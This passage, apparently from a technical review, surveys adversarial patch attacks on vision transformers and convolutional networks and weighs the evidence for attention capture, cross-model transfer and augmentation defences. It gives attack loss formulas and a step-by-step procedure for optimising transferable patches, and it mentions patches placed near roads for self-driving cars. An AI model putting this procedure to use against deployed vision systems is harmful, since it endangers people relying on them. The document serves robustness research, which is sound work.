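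Lovisotto and colleagues used a simulation to study whether a single key can score highly with every query at once. The attacker could change only one of a set of random tokens, and the attack counted as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave that token 99% or more of their attention. The change needed was smaller when the query and key weights were larger, when the vectors were longer, and when the tokens' average was further from zero.

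The distance from zero matters because it separates queries and keys into two clusters that are far apart. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving the patch's key in that direction raises its score with all of them at once. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving the key closer to some queries would move it away from others.

Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the combined query and key weights, the most these weights can stretch a vector. In the first layer, it was 0.80 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B. But DeiT-B was harder to fool than ViT-B in their tests, so a larger value alone doesn't predict which network is more vulnerable.

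### An attack on the scores

An ordinary gradient attack exploits this weakness poorly. Attention multiplies weights by values, so by the product rule the gradient has one part that runs through the weights and another through the values. For ViT and DeiT, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, because softmax is almost flat once a few tokens hold most of the attention. An attacker who follows this gradient changes the patch's content but treats the attention weights as constant.

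Lovisotto and colleagues therefore wrote a loss on the scores before the softmax, which they called Attention-Fool. With B for the score and i* for the token under the patch, the quantity that the attacker maximises in one head is the average score over all n queries:

L = (1/n) Σ_j B_{j,i*}

The attack targets every head and layer together by combining these quantities with a smooth version of the maximum, which lets it concentrate on the weakest heads. It also rescales the queries and keys in each head to a common size. Without this rescaling, the attack almost completely failed, leaving ViT-B with 81.6% robust accuracy instead of 0.1%. A variant that raises only the class token's score for the patch was usually the strongest.

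The extra loss strengthened the attack most against the original ViT. On 384×384 images, where a 16×16 patch covers 0.17% of the area, the class-token variant lowered ViT-B's robust accuracy from 13.2% under the ordinary loss to 1.9%, but lowered DeiT-B's only from 41.7% to 40.6%. The extra loss made almost no difference in targeted attacks.

Weak gradients may account for part of DeiT-B's apparent resistance. Lovisotto and colleagues found that patches tended to be less effective on networks where less of the gradient ran through the attention weights. They also found that, in the last layers, this share was generally smaller in DeiT models than in ViT models. Croce and Hein's finding that a better optimiser brought DeiT-B down to 0% fits this explanation.

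The clearest causal evidence comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional backbone into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues put a 64×64 patch, under 0.64% of the image, in the top left corner of 100 photographs and optimised it to make the objects disappear. They ignored boxes that lay mostly over the patch, so the results show damage to the rest of the scene. They then ran the same attacked images again, but replaced a single token in the transformer's input, out of at least 625, with the one computed from the clean image. The table gives mAP in percent:

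| DETR backbone | Clean | Patch, ordinary loss | Patch, attention loss added | The same patch, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 52.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 |

Restoring one token undid nearly all the damage, so the attack must have worked through that token. But restoring the same token hardly helped against patches made with the ordinary loss; with the ResNet-50 backbone, for example, mAP rose only from 34.9% to 39.0%. A patch can therefore disable DETR by capturing attention through one token, but it can also do considerable damage in another way.

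### Signs of capture in DeiT

For classifiers, most of the evidence is less direct. Gu and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel of an attacked image influences the network's output. With a token-sized patch, the most influential pixel lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet-50. The patch covered 0.51% of the image and accounted for 1.98% of the total influence on DeiT-small and 0.42% on ResNet-50. So the patch had about four times as much influence on DeiT-small as its area would suggest, but the most influential pixel was usually outside it.

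Gu and colleagues also used attention rollout, a method that traces attention weights back through all layers to the input. Attention moved towards adversarial patches and away from naturally corrupted tokens, which fits the two opposite rankings they found. But attention maps can be misleading. Lovisotto and colleagues made DeiT-B give wrong answers even when the attention map of its last layer barely changed, because a patch can act in earlier layers.

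DeiT's nearly uniform vulnerability across positions is a further clue, since it suggests that any token can draw attention from all the others. Gu and colleagues also moved finished patches without optimising them again. These are the fooling rates after the move, in percent:

| Model | Moved by 1 pixel | Moved by 16 pixels (one token) | Moved by 32 pixels (two tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 0.27 | 8.43 | 4.26 |
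| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| DeiT-tiny | 2.54 | 29.15 | 18.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

A transformer processes the pixels of every token with the same weights and adds the position separately, so a patch moved by exactly one token enters the network as almost the same vector. If the patch moves by one pixel instead, it straddles two tokens and its pattern no longer matches the weights. Gu and colleagues report in an appendix that, with a much larger patch of 112×112 pixels, the fooling rate on DeiT-small was 34.5% after a one-token move and 5.25% after a four-pixel move. On ResNet-50, both rates were about 6%.

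A token-sized patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images in its original place, but most of the effect disappeared when the patch was shifted, even with perfect alignment to the token grid. Gu and colleagues' description of the shifted patches as "highly effective" is therefore too strong. The experiment is also better evidence for the role of the token grid than for the role of attention, since any network that processes all its tokens with the same weights should show some of this pattern.

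The more recent *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the tokens under a patch are unusual before attention begins. The researchers converted the numbers in each token into a probability distribution and found that its entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread, was higher for tokens under a patch. They also found that altering the tokens over half of the patch was enough to disable it. They still describe the attack as a hijacking of attention, much as the work of 2021 and 2022 did.

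### Is attention really the cause?

Gu and colleagues tested their explanation by weakening attention's preference for high scores. Their method, smoothed attention, divides every score by a temperature T before the softmax:

α_ij = exp(Z_ij / T) / Σ_m exp(Z_im / T)

In the example above, a temperature of 1.3 lowers the score from 6 to 4.6 and cuts the patch's weight from 67% to 34%. Temperatures up to 1.3 made DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny harder to fool and rarely lowered their accuracy on clean images. LeViT also improved, but Swin improved only slightly.

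Smoothing reduced the fooling rate, but not close to zero, roughly as expected from the arithmetic. An attacker who can raise the score from 6 to 7.8 gets the 67% back. Dividing the scores by 1.3 is also equivalent to shrinking the combined query and key weights by that factor. This would lower DeiT-B's largest singular value in the first layer from 175 to 135, still far above the 0.80 of an untrained network. The experiment supports attention as one cause of the vulnerability, but it can't show how much attention contributes.

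MLP-Mixer offers a different test of the attention account. Its mixing weights are fixed after training, so a patch can't increase its own share of the weight. Its fooling rate is close to ResNet-50's, as the attention account predicts. However, this is only one model, and it differs from DeiT-small in size as well as in how it mixes tokens.

Swin is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues suggest that its local windows stop a single patch from capturing attention across the image, which would also explain why smoothing helped so little. But capture should be easier within a window, because a window usually holds only 49 tokens. If one token scores 6 and the other 48 score 0, that token gets 89% of the attention. On a 224×224 image, the window in Swin's last stage covers the whole image. Swin also starts with tokens of 4×4 pixels, so the usual 16×16 patch covers sixteen of them instead of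 one. Any of these differences could affect robustness. Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that patches still work on Swin through effects at the window boundaries, but they tested their method on ViT-B and DINOv2, which use global attention.

Stronger attacks show that a patch doesn't need to capture attention. Croce and Hein fooled DeiT-S, ResNet-50 and XCiT-S on nearly every image using the same loss, which had no attention term. ResNet-50 has no attention, and XCiT computes attention between channels, so neither has token weights that a patch could capture. Captured attention can explain why a plain transformer fails against weaker attacks or after fewer steps, but not why all three networks fail against a strong attack.

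How widely a network spreads its attention may matter too. *PatchGuard* (2025), an anomaly detection paper that shares its name with Xiang and colleagues' defence, argues that attention concentrated on a few tokens is easier to attack. In its experiment on BraTS brain scans, images on which a ViT attended to more tokens were less vulnerable. This is a correlation between groups of images, which may differ in other ways.

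### Attention without harm

Some tokens attract a great deal of attention even in images that haven't been attacked. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), these tokens usually lie in uninformative areas, such as a plain background, and have unusually large activations. One remedy is to train the network with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image and can attract this attention instead.

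*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect in OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer seemed to create the outlier tokens. By changing the activations of such neurons, the researchers could move the outliers to any position, or into an added token outside the image. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs the outliers somewhere.

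An outlier token loses information about its own part of the image and carries information about the whole image instead. Jiang and colleagues used this to defend against typographic attacks, in which a written word makes the model name the word instead of the object. They moved the outliers onto the tokens that contained the text. This reduced the attack's success rate on CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, almost the same as painting over the text did (7.6%).

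These tokens received more attention after the change but did less harm, because they no longer contained information about the text. A bright spot on an attention map is therefore not enough to show that a patch controls the answer. The attacker needs a token with both a high attention weight α and a harmful value v.

It isn't clear that the method would work against optimised patches. The tests used ordinary written words that no one had tuned to the network, and the defender located them with text-recognition software. An attacker with access to the gradients could include the moved outliers in the optimisation and look for a patch whose content survives the defence.

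## Does a patch made for one model fool another?

A patch usually works far less well on a new model than on the one the attacker made it for. How much of its effect remains depends on its size, how many models the attacker used to make it, and how closely the new model resembles them. Patches also transfer much better when the attacker wants any wrong answer than when the attacker wants a specific one.

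Transfer matters because few attackers have the target's weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of someone who puts up a patch near a road and is unlikely to know which network a passing self-driving car runs. This hardly hinders the attacker if patches transfer well, but if they transfer badly, using several different networks may give some protection. The paper measures transfer with a transfer rate, which is the patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the original. A patch that fools its own model on 60% of images and another model on 15% has a transfer rate of 25%.

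### Optimising on several models at once

An attacker who optimises a patch on a single network will partly exploit quirks of that network. Brown and colleagues countered this by optimising one patch on several networks together. Pintor and colleagues did the same for ImageNet-Patch and wrote the attacker's problem as

min over δ of E[ Σ_m Σ_j L(x_j ⊕ Aδ, y_t; θ_m) ]

Here x_j ⊕ Aδ is training photograph j with the patch δ pasted in after a random rotation and shift A, and E is the average over these random changes. y_t is the chosen class, and θ_m is the weights of model m. The loss L is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y_t.

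Minimising the summed loss favours patches that work fairly well on every model over patches that work very well on only some. Suppose one patch has losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0 on three models, so that they give the chosen class probabilities of 90%, 82% and 0.7%. A second patch has losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1, or probabilities of 37%, 30% and 33%. The attacker prefers the second patch because its total loss is 3.3, compared with 5.3 for the first. The second patch relies on something that all three models respond to, and a fourth model may respond to it too.

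Pintor and colleagues' procedure has these steps:

1. Start with a 50×50 square of random pixels.
2. Take a training photograph, rotate and shift the patch at random, and paste it in.
3. Run the result through each model and compute the gradient of the loss for every patch pixel.
4. Add up the gradients over all models and all 20 photographs, then change the patch in the direction that lowers the total loss.
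5. Repeat from step 2 with new random rotations and shifts, 5,000 times in all.

Making one patch with three models takes 60 gradients per round, or 300,000 in total. Testing the finished patch on another model takes only one run per image and no gradients, so a fixed set of patches can serve as a benchmark that takes little compute.

Brown and colleagues tested transfer by optimising a patch on four of five ImageNet networks and trying it on the fifth. To reliably make an unknown model predict a chosen class on any photograph, the patch had to be much larger than one meant to cause any error on a single photograph with a known model. All five networks were convolutional, and two of them, VGG-16 and VGG-19, differ mainly in depth. If the fifth model was one of these, the patch had already been optimised on a very similar network.

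### Ten patches and 127 models

ImageNet-Patch contains ten patches, each for a different class, such as "banana", "sock" and "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues optimised them on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, three convolutional networks that are old or small by current standards. They pasted each patch, randomly rotated and shifted, into the same 5,000 photographs to make 50,000 attacked images. Then they tested 127 models and described 15 of them in detail, in five groups of three.

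The table shows 12 of the 15, with all figures in percent. "Retained" is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or roughly one minus the fooling rate. The last three groups contain models from other researchers, and the table gives the first author's name.

| Group | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to make the patches | AlexNet | 56.2 | 11.3 | 20 | 25.6 |
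| | ResNet-18 | 69.7 | 28.9 | 41 | 43.1 |
| | SqueezeNet | 58.0 | 9.4 | 16 | 61.0 |
| Standard training | GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 67 | 9.0 |
| | MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 73 | 1.7 |
| | Inception v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 59 | 10.6 |
| Whole-image adversarial training | Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 62.5 | 49.5 | 79 | 0.5 |
| | Wong, ResNet-50 | 53.5 | 38.5 | 72 | 0.3 |
| Augmentation | Zhang | 56.6 | 19.1 | 34 | 9.3 |
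| | Hendrycks | 76.9 | 63.2 | 82 | 2.0 |
| More data | Yalniz, second model | 83.8 | 77.4 | 92 | 0.8 |
| | Mahajan | 73.5 | 50.7 | 69 | 10.4 |

The three source models kept between 16% and 41% of their accuracy, and every other model except Zhang's kept more than half. The patches had to work on new photographs, at random positions and on all three source models at once. On AlexNet, one of those models, they produced the chosen class in only 26% of cases.

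The groups overlap a great deal. Of the three models trained on much larger datasets, two kept about 90% of their accuracy, but the third kept 69%, hardly more than GoogLeNet. The augmentation group kept between 34% and 82%. Zhang's 34% may be due more to the patches than to augmentation. The model's clean accuracy is almost identical to AlexNet's, and if it is a modified AlexNet, as seems likely, the attacker had practically trained the patches on it.

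The three adversarially trained models lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy and the three standard models lost 20 to 28, although Pintor and colleagues describe the losses as about the same. In the full set of 127 models, the adversarially trained ones also kept more accuracy under attack than their clean accuracy would predict. Models trained on more data showed the same tendency more weakly. Augmentation did not generally help.

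These results are for random positions. Kimhi and colleagues' search over positions showed that a well-placed patch from the same set does more damage. Pintor and colleagues call their benchmark an approximation and recommend attacking the model directly to get an accurate figure.

### Why the chosen class rarely carries over

On the models used to make the patches, many of the errors are predictions of the chosen class. ResNet-18, one of these models, lost 41 points of accuracy and assigned the chosen class to 43% of the images. (The second figure can be larger because the patch also changes answers that were already wrong.) Among the models not used to make the patches, GoogLeNet lost 23 points but assigned the chosen class to only 9% of the images, and MobileNet lost 20 points but assigned it to fewer than 2%.

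This is partly because an ImageNet classifier can be wrong about a photograph in 999 ways, and all of them count as untargeted damage. Some of that damage is unrelated to transfer, because any patch near the centre can hide part of the object. A targeted patch must contain a pattern that the new model associates with the chosen class strongly enough for that class to outscore every other.

The patch often moves the chosen class up the new model's ranking, but usually not to first place. GoogLeNet ranked the chosen class first on 9.0% of the images, in its top five on 32.6%, and in its top ten on 48.2%. For Mahajan's model, the figures were 10.4%, 35.7% and 49.1%. A random guess would put the chosen class in the top ten 1% of the time.

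The pattern rarely pushed the adversarially trained models toward the chosen class. That class was in the top ten on 5.1% of the images for Engstrom's ResNet-50 and on fewer than 4% for the other two. Most of their lost accuracy therefore probably comes from the covered pixels and the distraction of an odd-looking square. The patches in this test were made without using any of these models, so an attacker who did use them might still be able to force a chosen class. Adversarial training changes the features a network relies on, and patches tuned to ordinary networks may miss those features.

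### Patches made for one photograph

A small patch tuned to one photograph and one model rarely fools another model. Gu and colleagues tested 16×16 patches made for each of their ResNets and DeiTs on the other networks in the set. The fooling rate was between 0.04% and 2.2% across all twelve combinations, compared with 30.6% to 63.3% on the models the patches were made for. Patches didn't transfer well within a family either. The rates in the two directions were 0.13% and 1.79% between DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, and 0.09% and 0.16% between ResNet-50 and ResNet-18.

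The patches transferred just as poorly to other photographs. When Gu and colleagues kept the model but changed the image, a 16×16-pixel patch fooled DeiT-small 2.1% of the time and DeiT-tiny 6.4%. With 112×112-pixel patches, which cover a quarter of the image, the rates rose to 13.4% and 21.5%, though some of that increase must come from hiding so much of the picture.

This doesn't contradict ImageNet-Patch. Pintor and colleagues used patches with ten times the area of Gu and colleagues' patches, made them on three models and 20 photographs, and moved them around during optimisation. Gu and colleagues wanted to measure how vulnerable each network is to its own strongest patch, so they did nothing to encourage transfer. Their patches failed even on the same model when shifted by a pixel, and switching to a different network is a much bigger change.

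However, making a patch larger and optimising it over several photographs doesn't guarantee that it will transfer to another model. Croce and colleagues' larger universal patches, optimised on a single ResNet, hardly ever made VGG predict the chosen class.

### Convolutional patches on transformers

The 15 models in Pintor and colleagues' table don't include a vision transformer. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, filled that gap by running the same ten patches on ten classifiers, two of them transformers. They used 5,000 photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy is generally higher. The last column gives the targeted success when they added Gaussian noise to the patched image. All figures are in percent:

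| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained | Targeted success | Targeted success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 66.6 | 10.5 | 16 | 58.0 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 29.8 | 39 | 46.1 | 78.3 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 46.5 | 59 | 11.7 | 39.4 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 66 | 4.5 | 30.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 60.9 | 74 | 7.0 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 82.7 | 97 | 0.71 | 4.1 |
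| Swin-Tiny | 85.7 | 83.7 | 98 | 0.67 | 8.9 |

Kumar and Agarwal interpret these results as showing that convolutional networks have an architectural weakness and that models with attention are comparatively robust. The experiment can't support that, because all ten patches come from convolutional networks. SqueezeNet's 58% comes from an attacker with full access to the model, while ViT-B/16's 0.71% comes from an attacker who had never used a transformer, so the two numbers differ in the attack as well as the architecture.

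The 0.71% would be a misleading measure of robustness, because ViT-B does far worse in white-box tests. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 3.1% by placing a 16×16 patch, about a tenth the area of an ImageNet-Patch square, in the corner of the image. Their task was easier, since each patch was made for a single image and could cause any error. But a network that keeps 97% of its accuracy under one patch and almost none under a much smaller one isn't robust to patches in general.

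The small loss for the two transformers agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that DeiT is more robust to random damage than a ResNet. A patch tuned to convolutional networks is probably little more than random damage to a ViT, which loses only 2.4 points.

Noise made the patches more effective on every model. With the three kinds of noise Kumar and Agarwal tried, targeted success on ResNet-50 rose from 7.0% to between 28% and 30%. Noise alone would not be expected to favour the patch's target class, so this rise must come from the noise and the patch together. Robust accuracy also fell, from 60.9% to 12.5% in the worst case, but the comparison doesn't include noise alone, so it's unclear how much of that fall the patch caused. Tests on clean image files may therefore underestimate the effect of a transferred patch in a grainy photograph.

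### From transformers to convolutional networks and back

Attacks can also transfer from transformers to convolutional networks, but they transfer better to other transformers. The clearest evidence comes from whole-image noise. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports results for noise made on ViT-B/16 with an existing method, TGR. The noise fooled ViT-B/16 itself 99.4% of the time, four other transformers 54% to 66% of the time, and four ordinary convolutional networks only 20% to 37% of the time. It fooled Visformer, which combines convolution with attention, 31% of the time, a rate closer to those of the convolutional networks.

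The most complete comparison of patch transfer between models comes from semantic segmentation. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) made one universal patch for each of seven networks and tested every patch on every network. Six of the networks were convolutional and one, SegFormer, was a transformer. Each patch covered 1.9% of a street scene, at its centre. They scored the networks by mIoU, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the area covered by either, averaged over all classes.

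Compared with a patch of random pixels, each patch lowered the mIoU of the network it was made for by 3.5 to 38.5 points. Across all 42 pairings of a patch with another network, mIoU fell by at most 0.23 points. The patch made for SegFormer lowered SegFormer's mIoU by 36 points but lowered that of the six convolutional networks by at most 0.17 points, and patches made for those networks were no more effective on SegFormer. Even among the three sizes of PIDNet, a patch made for one had almost no effect on the others.

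A year later, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (*OmniPatch*, 2026) got a patch to transfer on the same street scenes by optimising it on both kinds of network. They optimised it on SegFormer alone for ten epochs, because they expected a transformer to be easier to disrupt, and then on SegFormer and the small PIDNet-S together for another ten.

Adding the losses of two such different networks causes a problem. If one gradient asks for a brighter pixel and the other for a darker one, the two cancel and the patch hardly improves. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore added a term that measures how far the gradients agree:

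L_align = −cos(g_ViT, g_CNN)

The vectors g_ViT and g_CNN are the gradients for the patch's pixels on the two networks. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Minimising L_align steers the patch towards patterns that both networks respond to in the same way. These are the results, as mIoU in percent:

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Shekhar and colleagues' PIDNet-S patch | OmniPatch |
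|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S, used for both patches | 87.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 73.0 |
| SegFormer, used for OmniPatch | 74.3 | 74.3 | – | 67.8 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.8 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 73.9 |
| PIDNet-L | 90.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

On the four networks that the attacker hadn't used, OmniPatch lowered mIoU by 6 to 15 points more than a random patch did, while the older patch did no more damage than a random one. OmniPatch hurt PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L about as much as it hurt PIDNet-S, so it lost very little of its effect when transferred within that design.

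Some of the improvement over the older patch probably comes from the new patch's position. Aggarwal and colleagues put their patch where SegFormer was least certain, often near poles, and found that this worked better than the centre. The figures for the older patch match those that Shekhar and colleagues obtained with it in the centre. All four new networks are convolutional, and two are larger versions of one of the source models. OmniPatch therefore shows transfer to unseen convolutional networks, but doesn't test whether the patch would fool an unseen transformer.

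Choosing the source models carefully is another way to improve transfer. For object detectors, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) starts with the two models whose gradients are least alike, then repeatedly adds the candidate least similar to those already chosen. This is compatible with aligning gradients, because dissimilar models rule out patches that depend on one model's quirks, while alignment helps the attacker find a pattern that works on the models despite their differences.

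Patches don't always transfer between transformers either. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested universal patches for infrared images on four vision transformers from the CLIP family, all trained to match images with captions. Patches made on OpenAI's CLIP fooled that model 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset, but their average success rate across the tested models was only 31% to 51%. Patches made on Meta-CLIP averaged 13% to 28%. These averages seem to include the model the patches were made on; if so, the rates on the other three were even lower.

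### Black-box results that don't measure transfer

Some recent papers report much higher success against unknown models, but they let the attacker learn from the target. *Seeing Isn't Believing* claims more than 99% targeted success on both convolutional networks and transformers in what it calls a black-box setting. It uses a separate ResNet-50 to choose where the patch goes, but it trains the patch generator on a loss that includes the target model's probability for the chosen class. The attacker fits the patches to each target, so the 99% isn't evidence that a finished patch transfers to other models.

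The same applies to *Vision Transformers*, which presents its results as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. Its method section describes optimising a patch separately for each transformer, so the results apparently show that the technique also works on transformers, not that a patch made for a convolutional network fools them.

An attacker can also take a patch made for one model and refine it against another. *IAP* (2025) optimizes a patch for 400 steps on a ResNet-50, then refines it for 200 more using only the target model's outputs on at most 12,000 queries. The paper reports high untargeted success on several models with a patch 84 pixels wide. A low transfer rate therefore gives some protection against a patch made in advance, but much less against an attacker who can query the model thousands of times before printing the patch.

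## Do augmentation and more data make a model harder to fool?

Strong data augmentation makes a ResNet much harder to fool with patches of ready-made texture, but there is little evidence that it helps against patches with optimised pixels. Larger models and models trained on more data also tend to be harder to fool, partly because they are more accurate on clean images.

### Pasting and hiding regions in training

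Augmentation changes the training images at random, so the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. RandAugment applies a random sequence of edits, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the whole image. Mixup blends two photographs, a and b, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λ x_a + (1 − λ) x_b

ỹ = λ y_a + (1 − λ) y_b

With λ = 0.7, a photo of a dog and a photo of a cat become a double exposure labeled "70% dog, 30% cat".

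Cutout, random erasing and CutMix change only one region. The images they produce follow the same formula as an image with an adversarial patch:

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x_a + m ⊙ f

The mask m marks a rectangle, and f is what fills it. Cutout fills it with a plain colour, random erasing usually with random pixels, and CutMix with the matching region of a second photograph. In a patch attack, f is the attacker's δ.

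Cutout and random erasing hide part of an image but keep its label, which forces the network to rely on the object's other features, as *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) notes about Cutout. CutMix pastes part of one image onto another and divides the label by area, so if a piece of a cat photograph covers 20% of a dog photograph, the label is "80% dog, 20% cat". The network therefore learns to give a foreign region influence about in proportion to its area. A successful adversarial patch has far more influence than that, because it covers perhaps 1% of the image and determines the prediction.

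This could plausibly protect a network, but the fillers used in training are random, while an attacker searches for the most harmful one.

### Eight ResNets under texture patches

Bai and colleagues tested the idea by training ResNet-50 with every combination of RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. They attacked each network with four texture patches. "Retained" is again robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and all figures are in percent:

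| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 19.7 | 26 |
| RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 | 31 |
| Mixup | 75.9 | 31.5 | 42 |
| CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 | 64 |
| RandAugment + Mixup | 75.7 | 31.7 | 42 |
| RandAugment + CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 | 68 |
| Mixup + CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 | 52 |
| All three | 76.4 | 48.6 | 64 |

Clean accuracy can't explain these gains, because it varies by less than two points. Mixup lowered clean accuracy by one point but raised robust accuracy by 12.

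CutMix helped in every combination, by 8 to 29 points. Mixup helped on its own, but adding it when CutMix was already in use lowered the result from 49.1% to 39.8%. Bai and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible reason is that training code often applies either Mixup or CutMix to a batch, so adding Mixup would leave fewer images with pasted regions.

ResNet-50 trained with all three augmentations roughly matched DeiT-S's 47.7%. It did better with only RandAugment and CutMix, and still led 34.5% to 28.9% when Bai and colleagues raised the number of patches from four to ten.

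CutMix doesn't seem to work by making the network less dependent on texture. Bai and colleagues also tested their ResNets on Stylized-ImageNet, which removes local textures from photographs but keeps overall shapes. RandAugment with Mixup gave the best accuracy there, at 10.8%. RandAugment with CutMix gave 7.1%, below the 8.4% of a network with no strong augmentation. The network that was most robust to texture patches was therefore the worst at recognising objects by shape. This suggests that CutMix mainly teaches a network to tolerate foreign regions.

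That tolerance may depend on what fills the region. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three ResNet-50s for three epochs with semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over half of the training images. The networks became more robust to patterns with a different structure, but not to patterns in new colours. This kind of training is unlikely to prepare a network for pixels that an attacker has optimised if a change of colour is enough to defeat it.

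### The same augmentations against optimised pixels

Gu and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 with the full DeiT recipe, which includes all three augmentations. Four optimised patches, covering about 2% of the image in total, still fooled it 87.2% of the time. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with the same three augmentations, lost only about 36% of its correct answers to texture patches that could cover about 10% of the image. The two networks differ in other training settings, but the gap is so wide that the difference in attacks is probably the main reason. Augmentation also doesn't explain why DeiT-small, trained the same way, was easier to fool.

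It is hard to tell whether the DeiT recipe protected Gu and colleagues' ResNet-50 at all, because they didn't attack one trained with the ordinary recipe. Fu and colleagues did, using one patch at a random token position. Their 31.57% robust accuracy corresponds to a fooling rate of roughly 59%, almost twice the 30.6% that Gu and colleagues measured for one patch. Augmentation could explain this difference, but so could a stronger attack alone. DeiT-S had strong augmentation in both studies, and its fooling rate was also much higher in Fu and colleagues' test (about 91% against 61.5%), so their attack was evidently stronger.

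Any remaining protection disappears when the attacker searches over patch positions. Croce and Hein used such a search to reduce the robust accuracy of the public DeiT-S to 0.0%, even though the model was trained with Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing.

Pintor and colleagues found no general gain from augmentation in their 127 models, but this is weak evidence against CutMix because they used patches transferred from other networks. Also, at least two of the three augmentation models they describe in detail come from research on shifts and rotations, not on pasting or hiding parts of an image.

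Results for faint noise over the whole image are another reason not to generalise from texture patches. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) measured how rare successful perturbations are for networks trained with different augmentations. Every augmentation made them rarer except CutMix, which did best in Bai and colleagues' test. RICAP helped most, and it assembles each training image from pieces of four photographs, so pasting regions together is not in itself a disadvantage.

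More recently, Kumar and Agarwal trained a classifier to recognise images that contain a patch, and tested it on patches it hadn't seen in training. With RandAugment, its accuracy was 86%, or 78% when the images also contained noise. With Cutout, it was 83%, or 81% with noise. Such a classifier may help filter out attacked images, but the test didn't measure whether augmentation makes an object classifier harder to fool.

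The evidence supports using augmentation, particularly CutMix, to protect against hidden regions and borrowed textures, but its value against optimised pixels is unproven. A good test would be to run a white-box attack that also searches over patch positions against Bai and colleagues' eight networks, and to record the number of attack steps as well as the final accuracy.

### Normalisation can matter as much as architecture

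Choices in the training recipe that hardly affect clean accuracy can greatly affect robustness. Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without two normalisation techniques on CIFAR-10, which contains very small photographs in ten classes. Weight standardisation rescales the weights of each filter to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Group normalisation rescales the network's activations using averages over groups of channels within a single image.

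With weight standardisation alone, one patch fooled the network on 51.3% of images. With both techniques, the fooling rate was 71.1%, although clean accuracy was almost the same (93.6% and 93.8%). A ResNet-18 trained on 48×48 images, apparently with neither technique, was fooled on 42.2% of images. Changing the input size between 32, 48 and 64 pixels made little difference.

Gu and colleagues don't say why normalisation has this effect. Group normalisation may give the patch another way to influence the rest of the image. It computes its averages from the attacked image, so very large activations under the patch also shrink the activations elsewhere. The more common batch normalisation uses averages fixed during training, which a patch can't change. This explanation would not account for any effect of weight standardisation, which doesn't depend on the image.

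The experiment used one small network on one small dataset, so the size of the effect on ImageNet is unknown. But the 20-point difference between two versions of the same ResNet is about two thirds as large as the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 in Gu and colleagues' main comparison.

### Larger models

A larger model can have higher robust accuracy simply because it classifies more clean images correctly. Gu and colleagues' figures make it possible to separate this from a smaller loss under attack, because they trained all four of their networks with the same recipe. The last column estimates robust accuracy from the other two. All figures are in percent:

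| Model | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, 1 patch | Approximate robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.4 | 39.4 | 42 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.8 | 30.6 | 55 |
| DeiT-tiny | 72.2 | 63.3 | 26 |
| DeiT-small | 79.9 | 61.5 | 31 |

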